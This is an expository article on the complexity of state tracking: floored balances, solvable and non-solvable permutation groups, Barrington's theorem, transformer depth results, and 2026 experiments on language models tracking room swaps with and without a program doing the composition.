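A loyalty account has a floor but perhaps no ceiling. Suppose it starts at zero, and a deduction larger than the balance simply takes it to zero. If entry i changes the balance by aᵢ, which may be negative, the new balance is bᵢ = max(0, bᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ). Let Sᵢ = a₁ + … + aᵢ be the running total without the floor, with S₀ = 0. Then

bₙ = Sₙ − min(S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ).

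In words, the final balance is the total minus the lowest running total.

| Entry | Running total | Lowest total so far | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| −30 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| +10 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| +15 | 15 | −10 | 25 |
| −40 | −25 | −25 | 0 |
| +25 | 0 | −25 | 25 |

The formula holds because the floor writes off a shortfall exactly when the running total reaches a new low. Let mᵢ be the lowest total up to entry i. The formula bᵢ = Sᵢ − mᵢ is true at the start because both sides are 0. Now suppose that bᵢ₋₁ = Sᵢ₋₁ − mᵢ₋₁. Without the floor, the next balance would be Sᵢ − mᵢ₋₁. If this is zero or more, Sᵢ is not a new low, so mᵢ = mᵢ₋₁ and the balance is Sᵢ − mᵢ. If it is negative, Sᵢ is the new low, so mᵢ = Sᵢ, and the floor sets the balance to 0, which equals Sᵢ − mᵢ.

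The totals must include the initial zero. If the entries are +20 and +5, the totals after them are 20 and 25. Without the zero, the calculation would subtract 20 from 25 and give a balance of 5 instead of the correct 25.

The computation is in TC0 because threshold circuits can add a column of numbers in constant depth. The circuit computes all the running totals in parallel, compares them pairwise to find the lowest, and does one subtraction. AC0 isn't enough because it can't compute parity, and if each entry adds either one point or none, the last binary digit of the balance is the parity of the number of points added.

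A ceiling on the balance makes the problem easier in this classification. If the account can never hold more than 100 points, it has finitely many states and every update preserves the order of those states, so computing the final balance is in AC0. But the circuit grows with the ceiling, and for an account that can hold a million points, a grader should simply add.

How a running balance behaves depends on what the system does with a deduction that is too large. A shop's gift card usually declines the payment and leaves the balance alone. Suppose that every week someone tries to spend 20 from a card and then tops it up by 10. If the card holds 10, the payment fails and the top-up brings the balance to 20. The next week the payment succeeds, and the top-up brings the balance back to 10. To work out the balance after a year, a grader has to know whether the number of weeks was odd or even.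 Declining a payment is not order-preserving, since an attempt to spend 20 takes a balance of 20 down to 0 but leaves a balance of 10 unchanged. A ceiling doesn't prevent the alternation, which occurs even with a maximum balance of 20.

### Counters that control other counters

In some card games, a reverse card changes the direction of play. The state is then the current player and the direction, and "next player" adds or subtracts one place depending on whether the number of reverse cards so far is even or odd. Order matters again, since moving on and then reversing leaves the turn with a different player than reversing and then moving on. A single sum is therefore not enough, and the grader computes two. It first counts the reverse cards modulo 2 to find the direction at each entry, then adds the steps modulo the number of players, each with a plus or minus sign set by the direction.

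A group is *solvable* if such a sequence of counts exists for it. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, which requires a chain of groups that starts with the whole group and ends with the group containing only "change nothing". Each group in the chain must be a *normal* subgroup of the one before, so that updates that differ only by an element of the smaller group can be treated as equivalent and still be composed consistently. Treating equivalent updates as a single update gives a *quotient*, which must be commutative and forms one layer of counting.

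Tracking three people shuffled among three rooms requires two layers. If the rooms are numbered 0, 1 and 2 around a circle, each of the six rearrangements sends the person in room x to room s·x + r (mod 3), where s is 1 for a rotation and −1 for a swap of two rooms. For example, swapping rooms 0 and 1 is the rule −x + 1, which sends 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, and leaves 2 in place because −2 + 1 = −1, which is 2 modulo 3. A flip is any rule with s = −1.

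Now let Fᵢ be 1 if the first i entries contain an even number of flips, and −1 if they contain an odd number. If xᵢ is a person's room after entry i, then

Fᵢxᵢ = Fᵢ₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢrᵢ (mod 3).

Multiplying by the sign removes the effect of the flips, so each entry only adds its signed rotation. To get the final room, the grader adds all the signed rotations to the starting room and multiplies the sum by the last sign.

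| Entry | Rule | Flips so far | Signed rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swap rooms 0 and 1 | −x + 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2. Swap rooms 1 and 2 | −x | 2 | 0 |
| 3. Swap rooms 0 and 1 | −x + 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 4. Everyone moves on one room | x + 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 5. Swap rooms 0 and 2 | −x + 2 | 4 | +2 |

The signed rotations add up to −1 and the number of flips is even, so everyone ends up one room back, moving from room 0 to room 2, from room 1 to room 0 or from room 2 to room 1. Following each person through the five entries gives the same result, but a circuit can compute the sums in parallel. It can find all the signs at once in one layer of counting gates, then add all the signed rotations at once in another.

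Four items need a third layer. There are three ways to divide four people into two pairs, and any rearrangement of the people also rearranges these three pairings. Tracking the pairings is the same as tracking three shuffled items, which takes a count modulo 2 and a count modulo 3. Only four rearrangements of the people leave all three pairings as they are. One changes nothing, and the other three each swap two people and also swap the other two. These four commute, and two light switches are enough to record them. The layers have 2, 3 and 4 states, and the product is 24, the number of ways to arrange four people.

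Any group of permutations of four or fewer items is therefore solvable, because every subgroup of a solvable group is solvable. This also covers every system with at most four states, whatever its updates, because each group inside its monoid permutes some of those states. A group of permutations of five items may not be solvable, as the case of five people swapping rooms will show. But groups on many more items can still be solvable. A card game with 30 players and reverse cards needs only two layers, because the cards can produce only 60 of the possible rearrangements.

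*Logic Meets Algebra*, by Tesson and Thérien, surveys another way to describe these systems, by the sentences needed to state the answer. For aperiodic systems, sentences about entries and their order are enough, such as "some entry sets the owner to Ana, and no later entry sets the owner". Solvable systems also need sentences of the form "the number of entries with this property is i modulo m". The property may itself contain a count, as in "rotations that come after an odd number of flips", and this nesting corresponds to the layers.

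### When the length already gives the answer

A system can contain a group and still be in AC0. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara share a rota, and every entry in its log advances it by one. These updates generate the group C₃, but the number of entries determines whose turn it is. The circuit for 300 entries can therefore have the result built in and doesn't need to read any of them.

If the log can also contain an entry that leaves the rota unchanged, such as a comment, the log's length no longer determines the rota's position. The grader has to count the advances modulo 3, and the problem is outside AC0. The classification of word problems assumes that such an entry is always possible, so a word problem is in AC0 exactly when its monoid is aperiodic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* equates aperiodic systems with all finite-state problems in AC0. This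 holds for its word problems but is slightly too narrow in general, because some finite-state problems in AC0 are not aperiodic.

Barrington, Compton, Straubing and Thérien showed in 1992 that a finite-state problem is in AC0 exactly when the smallest system that solves it is *quasi-aperiodic*. *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages* (Göller and Manuel, 2026) gives the definitions. For each length s, there is a set of functions that records of exactly s entries can produce. The *stable semigroup* is this set for the smallest s at which records of length 2s produce the same set, and it is closed under composition. A system is quasi-aperiodic if its stable semigroup is aperiodic.

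| Allowed entries | One entry | Two entries | Three entries | Stable semigroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance by one | advance 1 | advance 2 | advance 0 | advance 0 only (s = 3) |
| Advance by one, comment | advance 0 or 1 | advance 0, 1 or 2 | advance 0, 1 or 2 | all of C₃ (s = 2) |

In the first row, the stable semigroup contains only "change nothing", so it is aperiodic. In the second row, the stable semigroup is the whole group. *One Quantifier Alternation in First-Order Logic with Modular Predicates* (2013) uses a similar pair of examples with two-element groups to show that the question can't be decided from the monoid alone.

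The criterion applies to the question as well as to the log. If every entry in a log toggles one of two lamps, whether the number of lit lamps is odd or even depends only on the log's length. Whether the left lamp is on depends on whether the number of entries that toggle it is odd or even. Real logs nearly always contain entries about other things, so a grader can rarely rely on the length.

Göller and Manuel prove that if depth is unlimited, every finite-state problem falls into one of three groups according to how many gates its smallest circuits need. The number is constant, between log n and log n · log log n (up to constant factors), or proportional to n, the length of the input. The rota that always advances is in the first group, and checking whether a log contains at least three complaints is in the second. Parity and finding the last write among unrelated entries are both in the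 third. Parity is harder than finding the last write because no constant-depth circuit with polynomially many gates can compute it, even though it doesn't need far more gates when depth is unlimited.

### Constant-depth transformers for every solvable system

Liu and colleagues turned these layers of counting into transformers. For a single counter, one attention layer gives equal weight to every entry so far. This gives the average advance, and from that the sum. The part of the layer that works on each position separately then looks up the remainder. For a group with several layers, the network follows the recipe for three items. It tracks the flips, relabels the remaining updates according to the signs, adds them up and undoes the relabelling. Some groups, such as the eight-element quaternion group, don't separate so neatly. For these, the network runs several copies of one counter and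 uses another counter to permute them. A solvable group with |G| elements needs at most 3 log₂|G| transformer layers, so 13 are enough for four shuffled items.

The same scheme handles resets. If the rota's log also contains entries like "Ana takes over", the network finds the last such entry and subtracts the number of advances before it from the total so far. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, chains of such components cover every solvable system.

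In this construction, the lookup table for remainders has to list every sum that can occur, so the network gets wider as the record gets longer, and each length needs its own network. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal removed this restriction in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. With the idealised transformer described earlier, which uses what theorists call averaging hard attention, a single network handles a given solvable system at every length.

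A flip-flop takes one layer in their construction, and a counter modulo a prime p takes eight. For the counter, the network first counts separately how many entries advance by 1, by 2 and so on up to p − 1. It then reduces each count modulo p, using an earlier method for division, multiplies it by the size of the advance and combines the results. It can't reduce the grand total directly because the division method only works for numbers no larger than the current position in the text, and the total may exceed that when the advances are large. A system made of k components, r of them counters, needs k + 7r layers. Three shuffled items therefore need 16 layers, and four need 32 because the last layer of the four-item system consists of two switches.

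However, actual language models use softmax attention, which never gives a position exactly zero weight. It is still an open question whether softmax transformers with logarithmic precision can also handle all solvable systems.

Shakerinava and colleagues studied state-space models that multiply each stored number separately by a complex number that depends on the current entry, so the multiplications commute. They proved that at finite precision a single layer can track only commutative groups, even though it can also add to the stored numbers. A model with k layers can track a group if and only if the group has a chain with k commutative quotients. Tracking three shuffled items therefore takes two layers, and tracking four takes three. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture.

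Results like these can be sensitive to rounding. An earlier theorem, which assumed exact arithmetic, showed that a version of Gated DeltaNet that can shrink stored values but never reverse their sign cannot track parity. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal found that if the model rounds to two decimal places, repeating one of its updates makes a pair of stored numbers alternate forever between (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16). The rounding errors produce the two-state switching that parity requires.

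Training may not find any of these solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on switch logs in which about half the entries were presses, and accuracy fell on logs with a different share of presses. The models had probably learned to count the presses and look up the remainder, then failed on counts they had rarely seen. Shakerinava and colleagues report that state-space models often fail to learn to track three shuffled items, even with enough layers to do so.

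The theory of length generalization built on C-RASP predicts such trouble for transformers. Yang and colleagues note that C-RASP contains no finite group except the trivial one, so it excludes even the light switch. It contains counters with limits if going past a limit makes the record invalid, as with brackets nested to a fixed depth, because a program can check those from the running total alone. If the counter instead stays at the limit and keeps taking updates, C-RASP may not be able to follow it. With only two levels, such a counter is the flip-flop, because "escalate" and "de-escalate" mean "set to high" and "set to low".

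## Five people swapping rooms, where every swap matters

Five people live in five rooms, and a log records every change in the form "X and Y swapped rooms". The answer under review lists who is in which room at the end. The log contains no room numbers, so a grader can't find someone's final room by looking up the last line that mentions them. Counting swaps also helps little, because the effect of each swap depends on where the two people are at the time.

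| Line | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dan | Eve |
| 1. Ana and Cara swapped rooms | Cara | Ben | Ana | Dan | Eve |
| 2. Ben and Eve swapped rooms | Cara | Eve | Ana | Dan | Ben |
| 3. Cara and Dan swapped rooms | Dan | Eve | Ana | Cara | Ben |
| 4. Ana and Ben swapped rooms | Dan | Eve | Ben | Cara | Ana |
| 5. Dan and Eve swapped rooms | Eve | Dan | Ben | Cara | Ana |
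| 6. Ben and Cara swapped rooms | Eve | Dan | Cara | Ben | Ana |
| 7. Cara and Dan swapped rooms | Eve | Cara | Dan | Ben | Ana |
| 8. Ana and Cara swapped rooms | Eve | Ana | Dan | Ben | Cara |

Suppose the answer puts Ben in room 1, Ana in room 2, Dan in room 3, Eve in room 4 and Cara in room 5. Three of the five people are in the right room, but Ben and Eve are in each other's rooms. A grader who skips line 3 gets this answer. Right after line 3, the grader's version differs from the correct one only in rooms 1 and 4. Every later line replaces names in the same way in both versions, so the difference stays in those two rooms until the end. Skipping any other single swap would also leave two people in each other's rooms, whatever the later lines are.

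Checking whether the number of swaps is even or odd does catch this mistake. An arrangement that can be reached in an odd number of swaps can never be reached in an even number. The log has eight lines, but the claimed arrangement is three swaps from the start, so it must be wrong. The check misses any answer that comes from skipping two lines, and it still leaves half of all arrangements possible.

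### Which moves produce every arrangement

Five people can occupy five rooms in 120 ways, and it takes at most four swaps to turn any arrangement into any other. Each swap puts the right person in one more room, and once four rooms are right, the fifth is too. The swaps therefore generate the whole group S5.

Other moves may produce far fewer arrangements. If five people sit in a circle and the only possible entry is "everyone moves forward one seat", only five arrangements occur, and a grader can track them by counting the moves modulo 5. Adding the entry "the people in seats 1 and 2 change places" makes all 120 arrangements possible. To swap the people in seats 2 and 3, for example, everyone moves back one seat (the same as four moves forward), the people in seats 1 and 2 change places, and everyone moves forward one seat. The same method works for every pair of neighbours, and swapping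 neighbours is enough to put people in any order. Swaps can also occur in a log that never mentions them, for example when spreadsheet cells are copied by way of a spare cell.

The number of items also matters. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) tests language models on swaps of four letters in four boxes. Its prompts look almost the same as those in a five-box test, but permutations of four items form a solvable group, so a few layers of counting are enough. *PAR* (2026) uses five boxes, trains models on at most 32 moves, and counts a longer sequence as correct only if all five boxes are right. This rule is sensible because an answer with three correct boxes may be only one swap from correct.

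### Computing with swaps

Barrington's theorem explains why five rooms are so much harder than four. In his doctoral thesis, *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, Barrington (1986) studied machines that follow a list of instructions and can remember only one symbol from a small set. He proved that five symbols and a list of polynomial length are enough to determine whether most of the inputs are true, and to solve every other problem in NC1. Earlier researchers had conjectured that such a machine would need an exponentially long list for the first task.

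In his construction, each instruction depends on one true-or-false input. It adds one rearrangement of the people to the log if the input is true, and another if it is false. Either rearrangement may be the identity.

The construction uses *five-cycles*, rearrangements that move all five people around a single loop. The notation (A B C D E) means that Ben moves into Ana's room, Cara into Ben's, Dan into Cara's, Eve into Dan's and Ana into Eve's. Four lines are enough to produce this rearrangement. Ana swaps with Ben, then Cara, then Dan, then Eve.

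A list of instructions *computes* a formula if its log composes to a chosen five-cycle when the formula is true and to the identity when it is false. In *Barrington's Theorem*, Viola and Zhou (2009) divide the proof into short lemmas, which correspond to the following steps.

**A single input.** One instruction is enough. It adds the five-cycle if the input is true and nothing if it is false.

Renaming the people can turn any five-cycle into any other. For example, if a list produces (A B C D E), renaming the people throughout it can give a list of the same length that produces (A C E D B). A log that put everyone back in their own room still does so after the renaming.

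Suppose a list produces the five-cycle σ when F is true and the identity when F is false. Adding the reverse rearrangement σ⁻¹ at the end gives the identity when F is true and σ⁻¹ when F is false, so the new list computes NOT F. The extra rearrangement can be part of the last instruction, so the list doesn't get longer.

**AND.** Take a list that computes F with a five-cycle α and one that computes G with a five-cycle β. By renaming, make versions that use α⁻¹ and β⁻¹. Then put the four lists one after another, in the order α, β, α⁻¹, β⁻¹. Hansen and Jensen (2010), in *Barrington's Theorem*, check the result with a truth table:

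| F | G | Log produced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | (nothing) | identity |
| true | false | α, α⁻¹ | identity |
| false | true | β, β⁻¹ | identity |
| true | true | α, β, α⁻¹, β⁻¹ | αβα⁻¹β⁻¹ |

The last result is called the *commutator* of α and β. If the order of α and β made no difference, the commutator would be the identity, and the four cases would look the same. The proof needs two five-cycles whose commutator is also a five-cycle, and Barrington uses α = (A B C D E) and β = (A C E D B). The next table shows how each room moves through the four rearrangements.

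| Room that began with | After α | After β | After α⁻¹ | After β⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Ana | Eve | Cara |
| Ben | Cara | Eve | Dan | Eve |
| Cara | Dan | Ben | Ana | Ben |
| Dan | Eve | Dan | Cara | Ana |
| Eve | Ana | Cara | Ben | Dan |

At the end, Cara is in Ana's room, Ben in Cara's, Eve in Ben's, Dan in Eve's and Ana in Dan's. This is the five-cycle (A C B E D), so the combined list computes F AND G. AND and NOT are enough to build OR, because "F or G" means the same as "not (not F and not G)".

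Each level of AND or OR multiplies the length of the list by at most four, and NOT adds no instructions. A formula of depth d, not counting NOTs, therefore becomes a list of at most 4^d instructions. If the depth is c·log₂ n for n inputs, the list has at most n^(2c) instructions, which is polynomial in n. Checking room swaps is therefore NC1-complete. For a balanced formula of size s, the 4^d bound is about s², which Cai and Lipton (1994) reduced to about s^1.81 in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*.

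### Eight conditions in 256 lines

For example, suppose someone wants to check whether eight conditions are all true. They can join the conditions in pairs, then join the pairs, then join the two halves. This formula has depth 3, so the list has 4³ = 64 instructions, and each condition occurs in eight of them. An instruction adds a five-cycle, written as four swap lines, if its condition is true, and adds nothing otherwise.

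If all eight conditions are true, the log has 256 lines and everyone ends up in someone else's room. If exactly one is false, the log has 224 lines and everyone ends up at home. Anyone who can tell from the log whether Ana is at home has worked out the AND of the eight conditions. The length of the log would also reveal the answer, but it can be kept constant by having an instruction whose condition is false write the same swap four times instead of adding nothing.

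A single AND gate can check eight conditions, so the 256 lines aren't needed for that. But the same recipe works for any formula of logarithmic depth, including ones that nobody knows how to evaluate in constant depth.

### Where the proof fails for solvable groups

With fewer than five people, taking commutators repeatedly eventually gives only the identity. With three people, the commutator of a swap and a rotation is a rotation, so the construction can compute the AND of two conditions. Combining two such ANDs would require the commutator of two rotations. But rotations of three people commute, so the result would be the identity even if all four conditions were true.

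With four people, the construction works for one more level. The commutators of their rearrangements are the even rearrangements, and the commutators of those are the identity and the three rearrangements that swap two people and also swap the other two. These four rearrangements all commute with each other, so the construction can compute the AND of four conditions, but for eight conditions the log always composes to the identity.

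A group is solvable if taking all its commutators, then the commutators of the group they generate, and so on, eventually leaves only the identity. S5 is not solvable because the process stops at the 60 even permutations, whose commutators generate the same 60 again. Barrington extended the proof to every non-solvable group. In some of these groups, a single commutator may not give the required element, but a product of at most g commutators does, where g is the number of elements in the group. The length is then at most (4g)^d instead of 4^d.

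With three people, one can still build a longer AND by adding one condition at a time, since a single condition can always supply the swap, but each addition roughly doubles the length of the list. Twenty conditions take about 1.6 million instructions this way, compared with at most 1,024 for five people. Barrington proved that exponential growth is unavoidable for three people if the log may compose to only two results, one for true and one for false.

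The failure of this construction doesn't rule out a cleverer one for solvable groups in general. Barrington conjectured that counting modulo fixed numbers can't even produce a majority vote in constant depth. If the conjecture is true, no cleverer construction exists.

### Composing neighbours in pairs

Tracking room swaps is no harder than other problems in NC1, because composing neighbouring entries in pairs works here too. The last round for the eight-line log combines the effect of lines 1–4 with that of lines 5–8.

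| Occupant before | Occupant after lines 1–4 | Occupant after lines 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dan | Cara |
| Ben | Eve | Dan |
| Cara | Ben | Ben |
| Dan | Cara | Eve |
| Eve | Ana | Ana |

Each of the last two columns starts again from the names on the left. You can combine them by following a name through one column and then the other. Dan is in Ana's old room after line 4, and lines 5 to 8 put Eve in whichever room Dan had before line 5. So Eve ends up in Ana's old room, as in the full table.

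A log of 1,000 lines takes ten such rounds. Barrington stores each rearrangement as a table of true-or-false values, one for each pair of an old and a new occupant, so five people need 25 values. Composing two tables takes four levels of two-input gates, one for the ANDs and three for an OR of five values. The whole circuit is therefore 40 levels deep, apart from reading the lines.

A model with a fixed number of layers can run only a fixed number of such rounds, so it can handle records only up to a certain length this way. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a model with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can track any finite-state system over n entries. That is 45 layers for 1,000 entries and only four more for 2,000.

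They also trained transformers to compose even permutations of five items and measured how many entries each model could process while staying at least 95% accurate. A model needed about 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 layers for n entries. By this formula, 24 layers are enough for about 310 entries, and 1,000 entries would take about 32. Making the models wider hardly helped. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven entries.

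He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Ceiling of a Task* and found that models with two, four and eight layers could track about 8, 30 and 110 entries, respectively. The formula from the earlier experiment gives only about 31 entries for eight layers, so these lengths evidently depend heavily on how the models are trained.

Some trained models seem to compose neighbours in this way. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to compose permutations and examined their internal activity. The models combined longer and longer stretches of the sequence from layer to layer. Some first computed whether the final permutation was even or odd, the same check that showed the answer about Ben and Eve was wrong, and then used pairwise composition for the rest. The method varied between training runs, and models that used the parity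 shortcut tended to be less reliable on long sequences. The researchers found no evidence that any model went through the permutations one by one.

### Random records are as hard as the worst ones

Logs whose entries are uniformly random permutations are no easier than the very peculiar logs that Barrington's construction produces, because anyone can disguise a particular log as a random one.

Suppose that a fast method gives the right result for 60% of random records, and someone wants to use it on the record g₁, g₂, …, gₙ. They draw random permutations h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and replace each entry gᵢ with

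hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ.

Since each hᵢ is a fresh random choice, each new entry is equally likely to be any of the 120 permutations, whatever the original entry was. Composing the new entries cancels each hᵢ in the middle against the hᵢ⁻¹ that follows it, leaving h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂…gₙ)hₙ. The person who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original result from this.

The fast method has a 60% chance of being right about the disguised record, even if the original was chosen to make it fail. Repeating this with many independent disguises and taking the most common result makes the chance of error as small as we like. All the disguises can be processed in parallel, and threshold gates can count how often each result occurs. If the fast method had constant depth, the combined method would too, and it would work for every record. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no constant-depth method can do this for long records.

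He and colleagues prove a much stronger version, under a slightly stronger form of the conjecture. For long random records, a constant-depth method can determine whether the resulting permutation is even or odd, but it can then do essentially no better than guess among the 60 that remain, so its success rate is barely above 1/60. This limit applies to a transformer that answers at once, regardless of its training.

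The result is about random permutations, not random swaps. The difference probably matters little, because 20 random swaps in a row come very close to a random permutation with the right parity. Real logs may differ from random ones in more important ways. He and colleagues give the example of a log in which at most three entries change anything. A constant-depth circuit can find those entries by counting and then look up their combined effect. An office that keeps a long log but rarely moves anyone has a log of this easy kind.

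### Two events without any working

Current language models have trouble with composition even when sequences are too short for length to explain the errors. Lee gave models sequences of permutations of five items and asked for the resulting state. Without visible reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B was right on 3 of 100 sequences with just two events. It usually gave the latest event as the new state. A model from the same family with 0.8 billion parameters was right on 296 of 299 sequences with one event, but on only 2 of 299 with two.

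When the 27-billion-parameter model wrote out intermediate steps, it solved 96 of 100 sequences with two events, 99 of 100 with four, and all of those with 8, 16 or 32. Its accuracy fell on longer sequences, where it got every intermediate state right in 23 of 25 sequences with 64 events, 6 of 8 with 128, and 1 of 4 with 256.

The theory of constant-depth circuits can't explain the failure on two events, because a single table could hold the results for all 14,400 pairs of permutations. Lee warns more generally that the asymptotic bound applies to a particular model of computation and does not establish what causes errors on finite inputs.

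An experiment by He and colleagues supports this caution. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on sequences of 4 to 16 rotations of an object, and gave them a table of what each rotation does. Without written reasoning, the models named the right final orientation at most 3% of the time. They did just as badly when the task only required adding numbers modulo 60, which a constant-depth circuit can do easily. The models had apparently not learned to do either kind of composition without writing out the steps.

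Writing out the steps removes the theoretical obstacle. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of constant depth can compose permutations of five items if it writes a number of steps proportional to the length of the record. Writing only as many steps as the logarithm of the length wouldn't help. The paired method needs few rounds, but each round has to combine many pairs at the same time, which a model that writes one word after another can't do.

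### A thousand room swaps

In November 2026, Lee tested how well current models keep track of rooms in actual swap logs. Each document, written in Korean, listed five people and their rooms, followed by numbered lines of the form "X and Y swapped rooms" and a question about where everyone was at the end. Five documents had 100 swaps, five had 300 and five had 1,000. Lee told the models not to run code or use tools, and counted an answer as correct only if all five rooms were right. The table shows the results for 1,000 swaps.

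| Model, reasoning alone | Correct documents out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 4 |
| Gemini 4 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 0 |

By chance, one of the five documents ended with everyone back in their original room. A model could have scored 1 out of 5 by answering, for every document, that everyone was in their original room. That answer would also have been right for an average of 1.4 people per document, more than Terra, Luna or Qwen managed. Nemotron scored zero because, on every document with 1,000 swaps, it reached its output limit of 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) before giving an answer.

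Three models therefore handled 1,000 swaps without a mistake. But five documents are a small sample. A model that gets only 60% of such documents right would still get all five right about 8% of the time.

The successful models reasoned at length to reach this accuracy. Sonnet used a median of 3,092 tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or roughly 30 per swap at every length. GPT-6.1 Sol used 2,389, 8,169 and 15,534, so it used fewer tokens per swap on the longest documents, but still about 15. Opus used 24,906 tokens for 1,000 swaps, took 161.6 seconds and cost $0.58 per document. We would expect this steady growth if the models work through the log line by line.

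### Letting a program do the composing

Lee also tried dividing the work between the model and a program. The model received the document in chunks of 50 lines and only had to list the pair of people in each line. The program then applied the swaps in order, looking up each result in a 120-by-120 table of permutations. Lee requested no step-by-step reasoning and used the lowest reasoning setting available.

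Seven models did this at all three lengths, including Terra, Luna, Qwen and Nemotron, which had solved none of the 1,000-swap documents alone. All seven read every line correctly and so got every document right. GPT-6.2 Sol, which Lee tested this way only on 1,000 swaps, improved from four correct documents to five. The following table compares the two methods for the models that had solved all five documents alone and that Lee also tested with extraction.

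| 1,000 swaps | Sonnet 5.5, reasoning alone | Sonnet 5.5, extraction | GPT-6.1 Sol, reasoning alone | GPT-6.1 Sol, extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136.1 s | 10.4 s | 313.5 s | 28.0 s |
| Mean cost per document | $0.333 | $0.148 | $0.203 | $0.114 |

Much of the time saved comes from processing the chunks at the same time, which is possible because reading a line doesn't depend on any earlier line. Processed one after another, the chunks would have taken an estimated 83.1 seconds for Sonnet and 150.6 seconds for GPT-6.2 Sol. The cost doesn't always fall by much. For Sol, which reasons more briefly, it fell only from $0.138 to $0.129.

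When the swaps are composed exactly, errors can come only from misreading a line. Two models with four billion parameters each misread 1 of 4,950 lines and 2 of 5,000, respectively, but each got only three of the five longest documents right. One of them declined to answer one document, and every wrong answer came from a single misread pair. To get 95% of 1,000-line logs right, a reader can misread only about one line in 20,000.

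Lee saw the same fragility on a larger scale with a small trained reader attached to the 0.8-billion-parameter model. In one run of 299 sequences, each 43,687 events long, the reader made a single mistake, at event 278 of one sequence. The state was then wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end of that sequence. In an earlier pilot, skipping events that the reader classified with low confidence reduced the share of correct final states from 80.2% to at most 1.5%. When one swap is uncertain, a grader should therefore report the result as unknown or track several possible arrangements. Lee's program can do either.

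The method that needed the least computation in the experiment used no language model. A regular expression (a fixed text pattern) picked out the two names in each line, and a program applied the swaps. This solved all 15 documents and took a median of 0.26 milliseconds for 1,000 swaps. Lee therefore advises against using a model to extract events that a parser can read.

A model is useful for extracting the changes when the wording varies too much for a fixed pattern, as in the issue-tracker comments. But separate extraction can lower accuracy. On 150 questions about long conversations, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 94.7% alone and 86.0% when it had to pass the changes to Lee's program.

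## Spreadsheet cells copied into one another, where overwrites add up to swaps

Entering a number in a spreadsheet cell is reset-like, and copying one cell into another looks similar. "Copy A1 into B1" overwrites whatever B1 held, and it is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. But three copies through a spare cell can swap the contents of two other cells.

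| Line | A1 | B1 | Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | b | s |
| 1. Copy A1 into scratch | a | b | a |
| 2. Copy B1 into A1 | b | b | a |
| 3. Copy scratch into B1 | b | a | a |

Repeating the three lines puts a back in A1 and b back in B1, and each further round swaps them again, although repeating any single line has no further effect. The three lines are not group-like on all three cells, because they permanently erase the original contents of the scratch cell. But each round overwrites the scratch cell before reading it, so its contents between rounds are not part of the state unless the final question is about them.

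The class of a task depends on the monoid that its updates generate, so it cannot be determined from any single entry. A grader who judged this log line by line would treat it as a series of overwrites and look for the last write to each cell. The last write to B1 is line 3, which contains only the name of another cell.

### Copying and writing constants

To find what a cell holds at the end, a grader can read the log backwards to the last write to that cell. If that line is "enter 38 in A1", the cell holds 38. If it is "copy C1 into A1", the grader has to keep reading backwards from there to find the last write to C1. The grader has to do these searches in order, because only the result of one shows which cell to look for next.

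If the log also printed the copied value, every line would in effect write a constant, and one search would be enough. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* creates easier versions of its test records by replacing each copied reference with the value it would have copied.

Composing the copies in a log gives an *origin table*, which lists where each cell's final contents came from. In the example, A1's contents came from B1, and the contents of both B1 and the scratch cell came from A1. With k cells there are k^k possible tables. The table doesn't depend on what the cells contain or how many possible values each cell has.

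Entering a constant is equivalent to copying from an extra cell that never changes, so "enter 38" becomes a copy from a cell that always holds 38. Because these extra cells stay fixed, entering constants adds no larger groups to the monoid.

### Why it takes six cells

Copies can't rearrange the contents of all the cells, because the first copy that changes anything erases one of the k original contents, and no later copy can bring it back. Any group inside the monoid, except the trivial group containing only "change nothing", therefore permutes at most k − 1 contents.

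With five cells, this leaves at most four contents to permute, and every group of permutations of four items is solvable. With six cells, copying can produce all of S5. Five cells hold the contents, the sixth serves as scratch, and three copies swap any two of the five. If each rearrangement ends by copying A1 into the scratch cell, the scratch contents depend only on the arrangement. The resulting 120 functions then form a group and compose exactly like the elements of S5, with "copy A1 into scratch" as the identity. The word problem for copying among six cells is therefore NC1-complete, as it is for five people swapping rooms, while for five cells it is in ACC0.

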